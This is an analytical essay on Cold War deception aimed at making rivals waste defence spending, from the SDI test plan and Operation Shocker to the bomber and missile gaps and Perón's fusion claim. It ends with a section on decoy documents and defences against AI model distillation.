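The deception plan was meant to make a near miss look like a hit. According to Mahnken, the test directors intended to blow up the target if the interceptor came close enough. Soviet observers would presumably have seen the target break apart and concluded that the interceptor worked. Unlike the CIA's Farewell operation, which fed false information to people who were stealing it, this plan relied on the Soviet Union watching the test. It also needed an interceptor that nearly worked, because an explosion with the interceptor far away would have looked suspicious. Mahnken says the early interceptors missed by so much that the directors never set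 off the explosion.

The plan was older than SDI, since the first test took place in February 1983 and Reagan gave the speech that launched SDI in March. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, says that the Army wanted to deceive the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks. Mahnken adds that the deception began as a way to keep accurate information from the Soviet Union and later became an attempt to make it spend money on its own defences and on countering American ones. His source for the later aim is a New York Times article by Tim Weiner, so the evidence that anyone wanted to use the tests to drain the Soviet budget comes largely from a newspaper.

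Weiner's article appeared in August 1993, and the Los Angeles Times summarized it the same day in *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. According to the summary, four unnamed former Reagan officials told Weiner that project officials had rigged the fourth test and faked other data. The former officials said Weinberger had approved the deception and that it helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny approving it.

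Members of Congress then asked the GAO to investigate, and it published its findings in July 1994. The four accounts disagree on several important points:

| Question | New York Times' sources, as the Los Angeles Times reported them | GAO | The Eagle | Mahnken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests did the deception affect? | Officials rigged the fourth | The plan covered the first two, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. It affected no result | Mentions no deception plan | The directors were ready to fake a hit in the first three and removed the explosive before the fourth |
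| Was the fourth hit real? | No | Yes. The interceptor used its own sensor and hit the target | Yes | Reports the official claim of a hit |
| Did anyone make the fourth target easier to find? | Says only that the test was rigged | Yes, by making it more visible in infrared | Mentions only a radar beacon, for safety and tracking | Yes, by illuminating it |
| Did the Pentagon mislead Congress? | Yes | It told Congress about neither the plan nor the altered target, but did not misrepresent the test | Denies any rigging | Doesn't discuss it |

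The GAO's account of the fourth test is the strongest because its investigators examined test data and records, while the New York Times relied on anonymous sources. The investigators found that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The Eagle emphasizes their conclusion that a radar beacon on the target could not have guided the interceptor, which had no receiver for it. But the Eagle omits the deception plan and the enhanced target, both of which the investigation confirmed.

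Leftover equipment may explain the disagreement about the third test. The GAO found that some of the deception equipment stayed on the target after the plan had ended, so a target could have carried the means to fake a hit in a test where nobody intended to use it.

Whether the Pentagon misled Congress depends partly on what counts as misleading. The GAO thought it reasonable to make the target more visible, because engineers weren't sure how well the sensor would perform. It also found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible. But a member of Congress who was correctly told that the interceptor had hit the target could easily have overestimated the sensor without knowing that the target had been made more visible.

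A military officer told the New York Times that the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that someone had used it improperly. Even with the best intentions, it would have been difficult to avoid deceiving Congress. If the directors had faked a hit, the whole world would have heard about it, so the Pentagon would have had to either brief members of Congress secretly or let them pay for the next stage based on a false result.

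Mahnken, drawing on the GAO's report, gives five reasons why the Pentagon dropped the plan:

- After two misses, it was hard to portray the system as highly reliable.
- If the Soviet Union discovered the bluff, it would think less of American technology in general, and this risk outweighed the possible benefits.
- SDI was becoming so large and complex that the deception was harder to maintain.
- The plan was difficult to manage within the bureaucracy.
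- It took up staff whom the programme's managers wanted for other work.

Two of these are complaints about staff and paperwork, which models of deception tend to ignore. The first is the biggest problem for any state that wants to exaggerate its technology. The Army could fake a hit only if its interceptor was good enough to come close to the target, and it no longer needed to fake one once the interceptor was good enough to hit.

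None of the GAO's five lines of inquiry covered whether the Soviet Union had believed any of this or spent money because of it. Nobody ever set off the fake explosion, so it cannot have changed Soviet spending. In June 1984, Soviet observers could have seen a real hit on an unusually visible target. The other false data that the former officials described might have had more effect, but they gave no example of a Soviet programme that it had started or enlarged.

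### What Moscow did about SDI

The allegation that American deception cost the Soviet Union tens of billions of dollars combines two claims: that Moscow spent that much in response to SDI, and that it did so because of false information rather than Reagan's speech, the money Congress voted or the real hit in 1984.

Even if both were true, the United States might have spent more than it made the Soviet Union spend. It had spent more than $30 billion on SDI by 1993. Most of that was not for deception, and a fair assessment of the deception would count only its own costs. But SDI as a whole would count as cost imposition only if the Soviet response cost more than the programme did, and "tens of billions" could easily be less than $30 billion.

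The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency found no sudden surge in Soviet weapons procurement. They estimated that it rose by only about 1 percent a year during most of the period from 1974 to 1985, roughly the Soviet rate of inflation. These estimates are weak evidence about SDI, because they cover less than three years after Reagan's speech and a research programme can grow without much effect on procurement.

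In November 1987, the CIA still considered a large Soviet response to SDI a possibility (CIA, 1987). It thought Soviet officials were probably understating the trade-offs when they boasted that they could counter SDI quickly and cheaply. It expected a comprehensive response, with both countermeasures and expanded Soviet missile defences, to require unprecedented spending and compete for scarce resources. Because this was a forecast of what such a response would require, it doesn't show that the Soviet Union spent the money.

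Soviet documents provide a more direct test. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined several of them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), including papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. In July 1985, more than two years after Reagan's speech, the Soviet leadership approved large packages of research on missile defence and military space systems. One package, D-20, dealt mainly with ground-based missile defence, and another, SK-1000, mainly with space systems.

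The Soviet plans had a projected cost in the tens of billions of roubles, but much of the work was under way before Reagan's speech. The defence industry had grouped its existing projects and ambitions under a new heading. An American who saw only the list of projects could have concluded that SDI had provoked a huge Soviet programme, when a good part of it would have existed anyway.

Soviet designers had begun work on laser-armed space stations such as Skif in the 1970s, so the idea did not come from SDI, though SDI may have given the project more urgency. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched a large test version of Skif, without the laser, on the first flight of its new Energia rocket. The spacecraft turned the wrong way when it fired its engines and fell into the Pacific. The Soviet Union never put a working version into orbit.

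Podvig finds that the Soviet Union soon identified ways to avoid a technological race with the United States. It concentrated on missiles that could get through a defence and weapons that could attack satellites, instead of matching SDI in full. These countermeasures cost far less than a space-based shield, and the Soviet Union was already modernising its missiles. In the terms of the budget example, Moscow put most of its money into an approach it understood and a smaller amount into research on the American one.

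Those who credit SDI with straining the Soviet economy rely more on what Soviet leaders thought. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that they were convinced "the great technical potential of the United States had scored again" and treated Reagan's announcement as a real threat. Mahnken says other Soviet memoirs confirm this. Soviet leaders knew how weak their economy was, which made a race in missile defence especially unattractive, and SDI drew attention to how far they had fallen behind in computers and microelectronics. The CIA also reported that some Soviets feared they could not afford advanced defences while expanding their offensive forces.

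This is good evidence that Soviet leaders were worried, but much weaker evidence that they spent a great deal. A government can be so alarmed by the expected cost of an arms race that it tries to negotiate an end to it before spending the money. In that case, SDI worked by discouraging Soviet leaders, who hoped to avoid future economic strain. Podvig doubts even this, concluding that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control and seriously complicated the negotiations. Westwick attributes the Soviet collapse to more immediate causes, including oil prices, ethnic nationalism, the war in Afghanistan and the Solidarity movement in Poland.

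Dobrynin's words also suggest that deception could have added little to Soviet alarm. If Soviet leaders thought that American technology had "scored again", they already expected it to succeed, and Reagan's speech was enough to alarm them. False data from a missile test could have strengthened that belief, but its effect would be very hard to separate from that of a president who sincerely wanted the shield and a Congress that was paying for it.

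Mahnken himself doubts that the United States could repeat its Cold War approach with China. The Soviet economy was a fraction the size of the American one, so the United States could start a competition, spend more than its rival and still win. He argues that provoking a response from China would be worthwhile only if it made China spend more than the United States, perhaps much more.

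## False secrets passed through double agents and stolen technology

When a government demonstrates a weapon, its rival's analysts know that it wanted them to see it. They are less likely to suspect this of stolen documents, because a spy service that has spent years cultivating a source tends to assume that the other side wanted to hide the documents he provides. If Country A secretly controls one of Country B's sources, it can choose which documents Country B steals.

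Country A has to give up some true information, called feed material, so that Country B believes the false information that comes with it. Country B will check what it can and will soon stop trusting a source whose reports keep failing those checks. But true documents build trust only if Country B thinks Country A would not have given them away on purpose.

Suppose Country B thinks a new source is equally likely to be genuine or planted. It expects 95 percent of a genuine spy's documents to check out, but only 80 percent of a planted spy's, because it assumes that Country A would hold back some of the truth. If ten documents in a row check out, Country B should be about 85 percent sure that the source is genuine. If it knows that Country A readily gives away true information to make its planted spies credible, and so expects 90 percent of their documents to check out, the same ten documents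 should make it only 63 percent sure. The most persuasive secrets are therefore the ones that Country B least expects Country A to give away, which are also the ones that Country A least wants to lose.

### Operation Shocker

In 1959 the FBI set out to get Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, to recruit an Army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the case, described it in a C-SPAN interview. The FBI knew that a GRU officer named Boris Polikarpov played volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House. Cassidy joined the games and sat on the steps in his uniform afterwards. After about six months, Polikarpov invited him to dinner. Spy services are wary of strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets, but Cassidy had offered nothing, so the GRU thought it had found him.

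Cassidy pretended to be a traitor for 21 years of a 23-year case. Wise told C-SPAN that Cassidy passed the GRU 45,000 pages. He photographed documents, some of them top secret, and left the film inside fake papier-mâché rocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved every document. According to Kirkus Reviews, a secret Pentagon committee weighed each piece of true and false information, and Cassidy started with material on a nuclear power plant at Fort Belvoir, Virginia.

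The attempt to mislead Soviet researchers came later. From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, where the Army developed nerve gas. He was in charge of filing, so the GRU had good reason to think he could see the formulas. Chemists at Edgewood had made a very deadly nerve agent, which Wise calls GJ, but it was too unstable to stay toxic inside a weapon. Cassidy gave the GRU the formula with the approval of the Joint Chiefs. Wise's sources told him the aim was to make the Soviet Union waste time, money and resources on an agent it could never use.

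GJ was a clever choice because Soviet chemists who made a small amount would have found it as poisonous as the documents described, and might have discovered that it was unstable only when they tried to store it. An early test exposes most fakes, but a test of GJ would have made the documents more convincing. However, instability is an engineering problem that determined chemists might have solved, and the United States would then have given its enemy a new weapon.

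Penguin Random House, the publisher of Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000), suggests that handing over secret formulas was risky because it might have led the Soviet Union to develop a nerve gas stronger than any other country's. The Soviet Union did develop Novichok, which Wise describes as ten times more powerful than anything in the American arsenal. But he did not tell C-SPAN that Novichok came from GJ, and the Soviet Union already had a large nerve gas programme and many other reasons to look for stronger agents.

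No better evidence is available that GJ wasted Soviet money. Wise learned about the plan from Americans, and in the interview he cited no Soviet record of what happened to the formula. The Army first told him that it had no file on the case, then admitted that it did and refused to release it. His main potential Soviet source, the GRU officer who had handled Cassidy the longest, would not talk to him.

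The operation's clearest results were in counterintelligence. The FBI identified all ten people Moscow sent to work on the case, including a Mexican student who later became a professor at the University of Minnesota. Two FBI agents died in 1977 when their plane crashed while they were following him. According to Kirkus Reviews, the operation was meant to expose Soviet spies, learn how they worked and keep them too busy to recruit real agents. The GRU's questions also revealed what it didn't know. The FBI could have achieved all of this even if no Soviet chemist had ever tried to make GJ. If the only aim had been to waste research money, 21 years of feed material would have been harder to justify.

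### Did American lies encourage Soviet biological weapons?

The United States also misled the Soviet Union about biological weapons, and the fear that the deception backfired is better supported in this case. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how American intelligence then told the Soviet Union that the programme was continuing in secret. One of its channels was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer working for the Americans. The operation had begun in the mid-1960s with the narrower aim of misleading the Soviet Union about which diseases the United States was turning into weapons. It apparently ended in mid-1971, after someone who had attended an FBI briefing alerted the National Security Council.

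During those years Soviet leaders were deciding whether to build a much larger biological weapons programme based on genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it went ahead with the programme and kept it going for about 20 years.

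Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg had already published a long history of the programme in 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they called the American disinformation "a horrendous mistake" because it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never ended its own programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the more specific suggestion that the disinformation "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

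Soviet behaviour fits this suggestion. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the Americans were developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing Soviet programme, had to win over some officials in the Ministry of Defence who thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. A trusted source's false reports of a secret American programme would have given him an excellent argument.

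But the Soviet decision is easy to explain without the disinformation. Zilinskas lists six factors behind it, and American deception is not one of them:

- The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, with officials who wanted to improve it.
- Its civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists were lobbying for the new techniques.
- The armed forces wanted almost any new military technology that appeared in the West.
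- Generals thought the weapons could be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
- The government expected to be able to keep the programme secret.

The scientists lobbied for reasons that had little to do with American weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Scientists like him would have claimed that the Americans were ahead even if Polyakov had not reported it. They could also point to published material, such as a 1970 article in a US Army journal about weapons that would affect only certain races.

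No Politburo document available to historians mentions the American disinformation, and none of the informants who described the Soviet programme had heard of it. Garthoff emphasises that Soviet leaders intensified the work in January 1973, but the American operation had apparently ended about 18 months earlier.

Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of the KGB and GRU must have known from raw intelligence that the United States had given up its programme. If he is right, they may have repeated the American lie without believing it, because it was useful to them. That would still be an effect of the disinformation, though not the one a deceiver intends. The false reports most likely strengthened the position of people who already wanted the Soviet programme. How much this changed spending, if at all, is unknown.

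Even a large effect would not have been a success for the United States. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced drug-resistant strains of anthrax. An accident at one of its plants in 1979 killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Nobody has shown that the Americans were trying to make the Soviet Union spend more, and it is hard to see why they would have wanted more spent on anthrax, even though the Soviet Union spent the money without perfecting missile warheads to deliver the diseases.

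### The Farewell shopping list

Cassidy's only clues to what Soviet researchers wanted were the questions that his handlers asked. In 1981 the United States obtained a nearly complete list. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence called "Farewell", had photographed 4,000 KGB documents about the theft of Western technology. Gus Weiss had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and helped devise the American response.

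The KGB had set up a unit called Directorate T in 1970 to collect foreign research, and its officers abroad formed a network called Line X. Soviet ministries and research bodies told the officers what to get. Vetrov's documents named more than 200 Line X officers, showed that the network had met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements, and listed what it still needed. Weiss concluded that the Soviet armed forces and civilian industry were largely basing their research on the West's.

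This made the Soviet Union unusually easy to deceive. A deceiver normally has to persuade a rival that some technology is worth having, but Soviet officials had already decided what they wanted and assigned people to get it. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to CIA director William Casey that the United States supply altered versions of the items on the list that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. The CIA project team studied Vetrov's documents and export licence applications, American companies helped prepare the products, and the CIA and FBI got them to Line X.

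Weiss argued that the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviet Union would then distrust everything Line X had collected. His argument is plausible for components and software, where a hidden flaw can be expensive and a buyer who suspects one has to test everything. It is less convincing for scientific ideas, which Soviet researchers could check by experiment, as Kurchatov's colleagues had done with the atomic secrets.

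Weiss claims that the programme had great success, but he gives few details that anyone could check:

| What Weiss says happened | What supports it | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment | Weiss's word | He names no equipment and no failure |
| Flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline | Weiss's word | He doesn't say what damage they did |
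| Defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory | Weiss's word | He names no plant and gives no cost |
| The Pentagon planted misleading information on stealth, space defence and tactical aircraft | Aviation Week reported a similar programme in 1986 | He identifies no Soviet project that it changed |
| The Soviet space shuttle was a design that NASA had rejected | A conversation with NASA's head, James Fletcher | The Soviet shuttle looked very like the one NASA built, and it completed an uncrewed flight in 1988 |

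Most of these effects would be sabotage. A failed chip would force the Soviet Union to make a repair and lose some production, but wouldn't lead it to fund the wrong research. Only the false information about aircraft and space defence, and perhaps the shuttle design, could have sent engineers in a different direction for years. The Soviet shuttle was expensive and flew only once, but a stolen drawing explains little of that, so the shuttle is a weaker example for Weiss than it may appear. The Soviet Union chose to build it largely because the United States was building one, and abandoned the project as the Soviet economy collapsed.

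Weiss also says that nobody ever detected the programme, but he was in a poor position to know. Soviet investigators learned of Vetrov's spying after his arrest for stabbing a colleague to death, which gave the KGB good reason to suspect anything Line X had acquired since 1981. Retellings add little confirmation. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024), an article in a journal for former intelligence officers, relies on Weiss for its description of the Soviet unit.

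The expulsions are much better documented. NATO governments used Vetrov's information to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and France publicly expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983. Weiss says this collapsed Line X's operations in Europe. It would also have removed many of the people who could carry altered products to Moscow. It is difficult for a government to break up a spy network and also keep passing false secrets through it for long.

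### The pipeline explosion

Weiss's article does not mention the most famous story about Farewell. It appears in the 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff. Reed claimed that the CIA had planted sabotaged control software that blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in the summer of 1982, and he described the explosion as the largest non-nuclear one ever seen from space.

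Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the Tyumen region at the time, rejected this account. He remembered a pipeline explosion that April, but said poor construction had caused it and workers had repaired the damage within a day. A retired KGB officer might have reasons to deny an American success, so his denial isn't conclusive.

The timetable is another problem for Reed's story. Weiss made his proposal in January 1982. In about six months, the CIA would have had to find out which software the pipeline needed, alter it without leaving signs, get Line X to steal it and wait for Soviet engineers to install it. Weiss wrote about flawed turbines on a pipeline but didn't mention an explosion, though he had every reason to report such a success. Until someone produces Soviet records or American operational files, the explosion is weak evidence for what planted technology can do.

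### Klaus Fuchs and the wrong hydrogen bomb

A spy can also send a rival towards a dead end without anyone intending it. Klaus Fuchs, whose reports on the plutonium bomb had saved Soviet scientists a lot of work, also gave them what he believed was valuable research on an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, later known as the "classical Super". In this design, an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and fusion would spread along it. In 1950, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others indicated that the fuel would lose energy too quickly to keep burning. In 1951, Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that worked.

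Soviet physicists called their version the "tube". German Goncharov, a Russian weapons physicist who later wrote about the programme's history, described how Fuchs gave his Soviet contact detailed material on the American work in March 1948. Stalin and Beria received it within weeks, and in June the government ordered more research on the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists did not give up on the tube until 1954, about four years after American calculations had indicated that the same idea would not work.

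Fuchs may therefore have delayed some Soviet designers by several years, but probably not the whole programme. Soviet physicists had begun studying a similar idea by the end of 1945. The Americans also spent years on the Super, so some of the delay came from the difficulty of the physics. The March 1948 documents included an early form of the idea of using radiation from the atomic bomb to compress the fuel. This idea later proved important, though Soviet scientists did not see its value at the time.

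The alarm that Fuchs's material caused also helped the Soviet Union, because it led Moscow to hire more physicists, some of whom found a better design. In June 1948 the government set up a second group under the physicist Igor Tamm to check the work on the tube. One of its members, Andrei Sakharov, soon proposed a different design, the "layer cake", which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. In November 1955 it tested a bomb based on the same principle as Teller and Ulam's.

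Country A would find it hard to copy this episode deliberately. The Super was convincing because some of the best physicists in the United States believed in it. A forger would have needed physicists of similar ability to spend months producing plausible calculations. Those physicists would also have had to know where the idea failed and hide the flaw from equally good physicists in Moscow.

### Machine-made decoys and spoiled outputs

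Computers have made forgery on this scale much easier, at least for documents. In 2021 a team at Dartmouth College led by the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian described WE-FORGE, a system that writes fake versions of technical documents. It picks out the important concepts in a real document, uses a language model of the time to find related terms, and substitutes those that are close enough to be believable but different enough to make the document wrong. An owner can store many of these fakes alongside the original.

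The team altered patents in computer science and chemistry and asked people who knew the subjects to pick out the real ones. The fakes fooled participants often enough that the researchers called the fakes highly believable. But the participants only read the patents, whereas a thief with money would try to make the chemicals or run the programs.

Decoys make theft more expensive even if every fake eventually fails. Suppose a thief steals ten versions of a formula, only one of them real, and testing each one costs $2 million. If he can't tell them apart by reading, he will have to test between five and six versions on average, at a cost of about $11 million. He could reduce that cost by comparing the versions, because if each fake changes a different detail, the true value of every detail will appear in most copies. The owner also has to keep its own staff from using a fake by mistake.

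AI developers face a different kind of theft, called distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their model's answers without breaking into anything. The simplest defence is to withhold some of the model's output. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full version, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through fraudulent accounts, said it was working on ways to make its models' outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for customers.

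Researchers have tested defences that go further by making a model's answers less useful for training other models. In 2025 Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and colleagues described a method called antidistillation sampling. A language model writes by choosing one word or part of a word at a time, usually from several reasonable candidates. The method estimates how much each candidate would harm a smaller model trained on the text, and makes the more harmful ones more likely to be chosen. On mathematics problems, models trained on the altered reasoning did much worse than models trained on ordinary reasoning, even when the original model answered about equally well in both cases. Stronger protection made the original model less accurate, so a developer that used it too heavily would give its own customers worse answers.

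Such defences may not last. In 2021 another team trained "nasty teachers", image-recognition models that were nearly as accurate as normal ones but gave misleading information about their second and third choices. Models that learned from them performed worse. The following year, other researchers found ways to recover much of the lost performance. A developer distilling a language model can also compare its outputs with those of other models, or keep only the answers it can verify.

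These tools are meant to protect secrets, not to steer a state's research budget. A company using WE-FORGE wants a thief to waste effort on its formula and doesn't care what he spends his money on next. A developer that spoils its outputs wants a copy to be worse than the original. To divert Country B's budget, either deception would also have to persuade officials that a whole line of research deserved more money, and neither test measured anything like that. The deception could even hurt the defender, because a laboratory that can no longer copy cheaply has a stronger reason to pay for its own research.

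## Public boasts and false claims that made others spend more

Developers aim decoy documents and spoiled outputs at thieves, but a public boast reaches everybody, including generals, voters and scientists who may respond by strengthening their own country. In the 1950s the Soviet Union greatly exaggerated how many bombers and missiles it had, and the United States went on to build many more of both.

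### Ten bombers over Moscow

In April 1955, American observers in Moscow watched rehearsals for the May Day parade and saw as many as ten new jet bombers flying in formation. Only one had appeared in the previous year's parade. A note for the National Security Council, *NSC Briefing* (1955), concluded that the Soviet heavy bomber programme was substantially more advanced than analysts had thought. The analysts had expected series production to begin only in the third quarter of 1955, with 50 bombers in service by mid-1957.

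The ten aircraft, which Americans later called Bisons, were real, so the alarm began with accurate information. But according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet strategy, the same ten aircraft apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so spectators thought there were at least 20. Analysts reasonably assumed that other planes were out of service and estimated a total fleet of up to 40, when the ten were probably the only Bisons that existed.

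Accounts of the display differ. The CIA history places it on both Aviation Day and May Day, while Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes a July air show where ten bombers of two types passed the stand six times. The Soviet Union also showed three examples of another new heavy bomber, the Bear, that month.

The display misled analysts partly because it agreed with what they already expected. In their joint estimate of March 1956, reprinted in the CIA history, the American intelligence agencies reasoned that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft until 1959, and would therefore put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies acknowledged that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did, and it built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Before the display, the agencies had projected about 100 jet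 heavy bombers by mid-1959, much closer to the truth than the later figures.

The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* recounts that American U-2 spy planes made five flights over the Soviet Union between 20 June and 10 July 1956. Their photographs disproved the US Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the photographs were secret, so they could not calm the public debate, and the agencies continued to overstate Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957.

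In 1957 a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, complained that the United States had too few long-range jet bombers and no programme to produce enough (*The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s. The Soviet Union had pretended to be ahead in heavy bombers but ended up far behind, with about 100 Bears in service along with its Bisons.

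The display cannot explain all of those B-52s. Arms Control Wonk notes that as early as January 1948, a presidential commission had called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable. The Air Force and its supporters already wanted a large fleet, and the display gave them a better argument, much as SDI later helped the Soviet defence industry promote its existing projects. The display plausibly sped up production, but simple subtraction cannot show how many bombers the United States would have built without it.

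### Khrushchev's missiles

The missile gap also began with a real Soviet achievement. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, write that Americans began to fear in 1957 that the Soviet programme had overtaken their own, although the CIA had drafted its first estimate of Soviet missiles in 1954.

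The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made claims that outsiders couldn't check. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not say how far the missiles could fly, so listeners could assume they had a long range.

| Date | Who made the claim or estimate | Soviet missiles |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | American intelligence | Up to 10 prototype ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
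| August 1958 | American intelligence | Capacity to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| November 1959 | Khrushchev | 250 missiles of unstated range from one factory in a year |
| September 1961 | American intelligence | 10 to 25 ICBM launchers |
| Later recollection | Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the US government on nuclear war | Four ICBMs in 1961 |

The August 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build if its leaders wanted to, but they are easy to misread as a forecast of what it would build. By September 1961, Corona spy satellite photographs had shown analysts how few launch sites the Soviets had. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* quotes Ellsberg's much lower count of four missiles at a single site, when the United States had about forty. Even if the true number was closer to 25 than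 to four, the United States was ahead.

The Soviet Union probably did not want the United States to spend more. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for RAND, describes a Soviet attempt to deceive the West by using strategic weapons for political ends, with threats that went beyond what the Soviet Union could do. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled asking his father how he could boast of mass-producing missiles when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev replied that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it, because then they would not attack.

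Sergei's account is a son's recollection, which is weaker evidence than a policy document would be. Mihalka notes in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that little direct evidence of Soviet strategic aims had come to light, so analysts had to infer them by comparing Soviet claims with the forces the country deployed. This comparison clearly shows that the claims were exaggerated, but it is weaker evidence of why. If Sergei was right, the boast was meant to make Americans cautious, but it also gave them a reason to buy more missiles, which their country could afford.

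### Deception, service rivalry and an election

The timing suggests that Khrushchev's boasts affected American politics more than American intelligence. The forecast of 500 missiles came more than a year before his remark about the factory. CIA projections had been falling since late 1957, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, but in 1959 and 1960 the public mistakenly believed that the Soviet lead was growing, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

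Even without Khrushchev's claims, analysts could have made much the same mistake from the rocket tests and their limited view of Soviet factories. A working ICBM was hard-to-fake evidence that the Soviet Union could build one. It didn't show that hundreds had been built, but the United States had just been surprised by one rocket and was unwilling to assume that the rest did not exist.

The armed services read the same evidence differently. According to the Bulletin, officials sidelined dissenting opinions from the Army and the Navy. The services competed for money, and a large Soviet missile force would have been a strong argument for Air Force bombers and missiles, so each side had an interest in its own reading. Those interests don't show that anyone lied, and the Army and Navy were right.

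President Dwight Eisenhower was hard to frighten. According to Arms Control Wonk, he played down Sputnik in public, calling it "one small ball", and his popularity fell sharply. A boast could affect spending without fooling the president, because voters and members of Congress could still demand more weapons.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association is fairly lenient about his numbers, since intelligence agencies had given him estimates that they later lowered. It is more critical of his suggestion that a new administration could change the underlying situation. After taking office in January 1961, he sped up the Polaris submarine missile and Minuteman ICBM programs.

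Minuteman entered service in October 1962, a year after the September 1961 estimate, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of them. American leaders already knew that the gap was imaginary when most of these missiles were deployed. The false belief may have helped the programme gain support, but it cannot explain why the programme continued. Kennedy's advisers also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, and both Polaris and Minuteman could do so whether or not the Soviet Union had a lead.

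The Bulletin's essay draws on the robotics researcher Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying something unachievable. The missile gap suggests that such a deception could backfire. ICBMs were achievable, and the United States was already developing its own. It believed it was behind but could catch up, so it put more money into designs that worked.

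### Perón's fusion reactor

On 24 March 1951, President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had produced atomic energy by controlled fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, had led the work. According to *Proyecto Huemul*, an account by the international fusion project ITER, Richter persuaded the authorities to build him a secret laboratory on an island in an Andean lake, with a 40-foot-high concrete bunker for the reactor. The project cost the equivalent of nearly €250 million today. On 16 February 1951, Richter's team fed hydrogen into an electric arc and reported a "net positive result".

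The claim was false, but it was not necessarily a deception by the Argentine state. Perón had spent his government's money on the project and appears to have believed in it, which would make him the first person the claim misled. Richter may have believed it too. After his behaviour became erratic, the government appointed a panel to examine his work. Luzuriaga (2005), in *Even in Translation, Richter’s ‘Science’ Unimpressive*, explains that one member, the physicist José Balseiro, used rough calculations to show that the method could not work. The panel reported to Perón in September 1952 that the temperatures in Richter's experiments were far too low for fusion.

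The project ended soon afterwards. *End of a Project* (Physics Today, January 1953) repeated an unconfirmed newspaper report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers and arrested Richter.

By then the announcement had helped to start a much better programme in the United States. Lyman Spitzer, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, heard the news and wondered how anyone could achieve controlled fusion. He thought of holding the hot gas in place with magnetic fields, rather than copying Richter's electric arc, and called his device a stellarator. He met officials of the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May 1951, seven weeks after Perón's announcement, and submitted a written proposal in July. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr.* (1958) describes the resulting work at Princeton as a large part of a secret national programme, with parallel experiments using other designs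 at Los Alamos, Berkeley and Oak Ridge.

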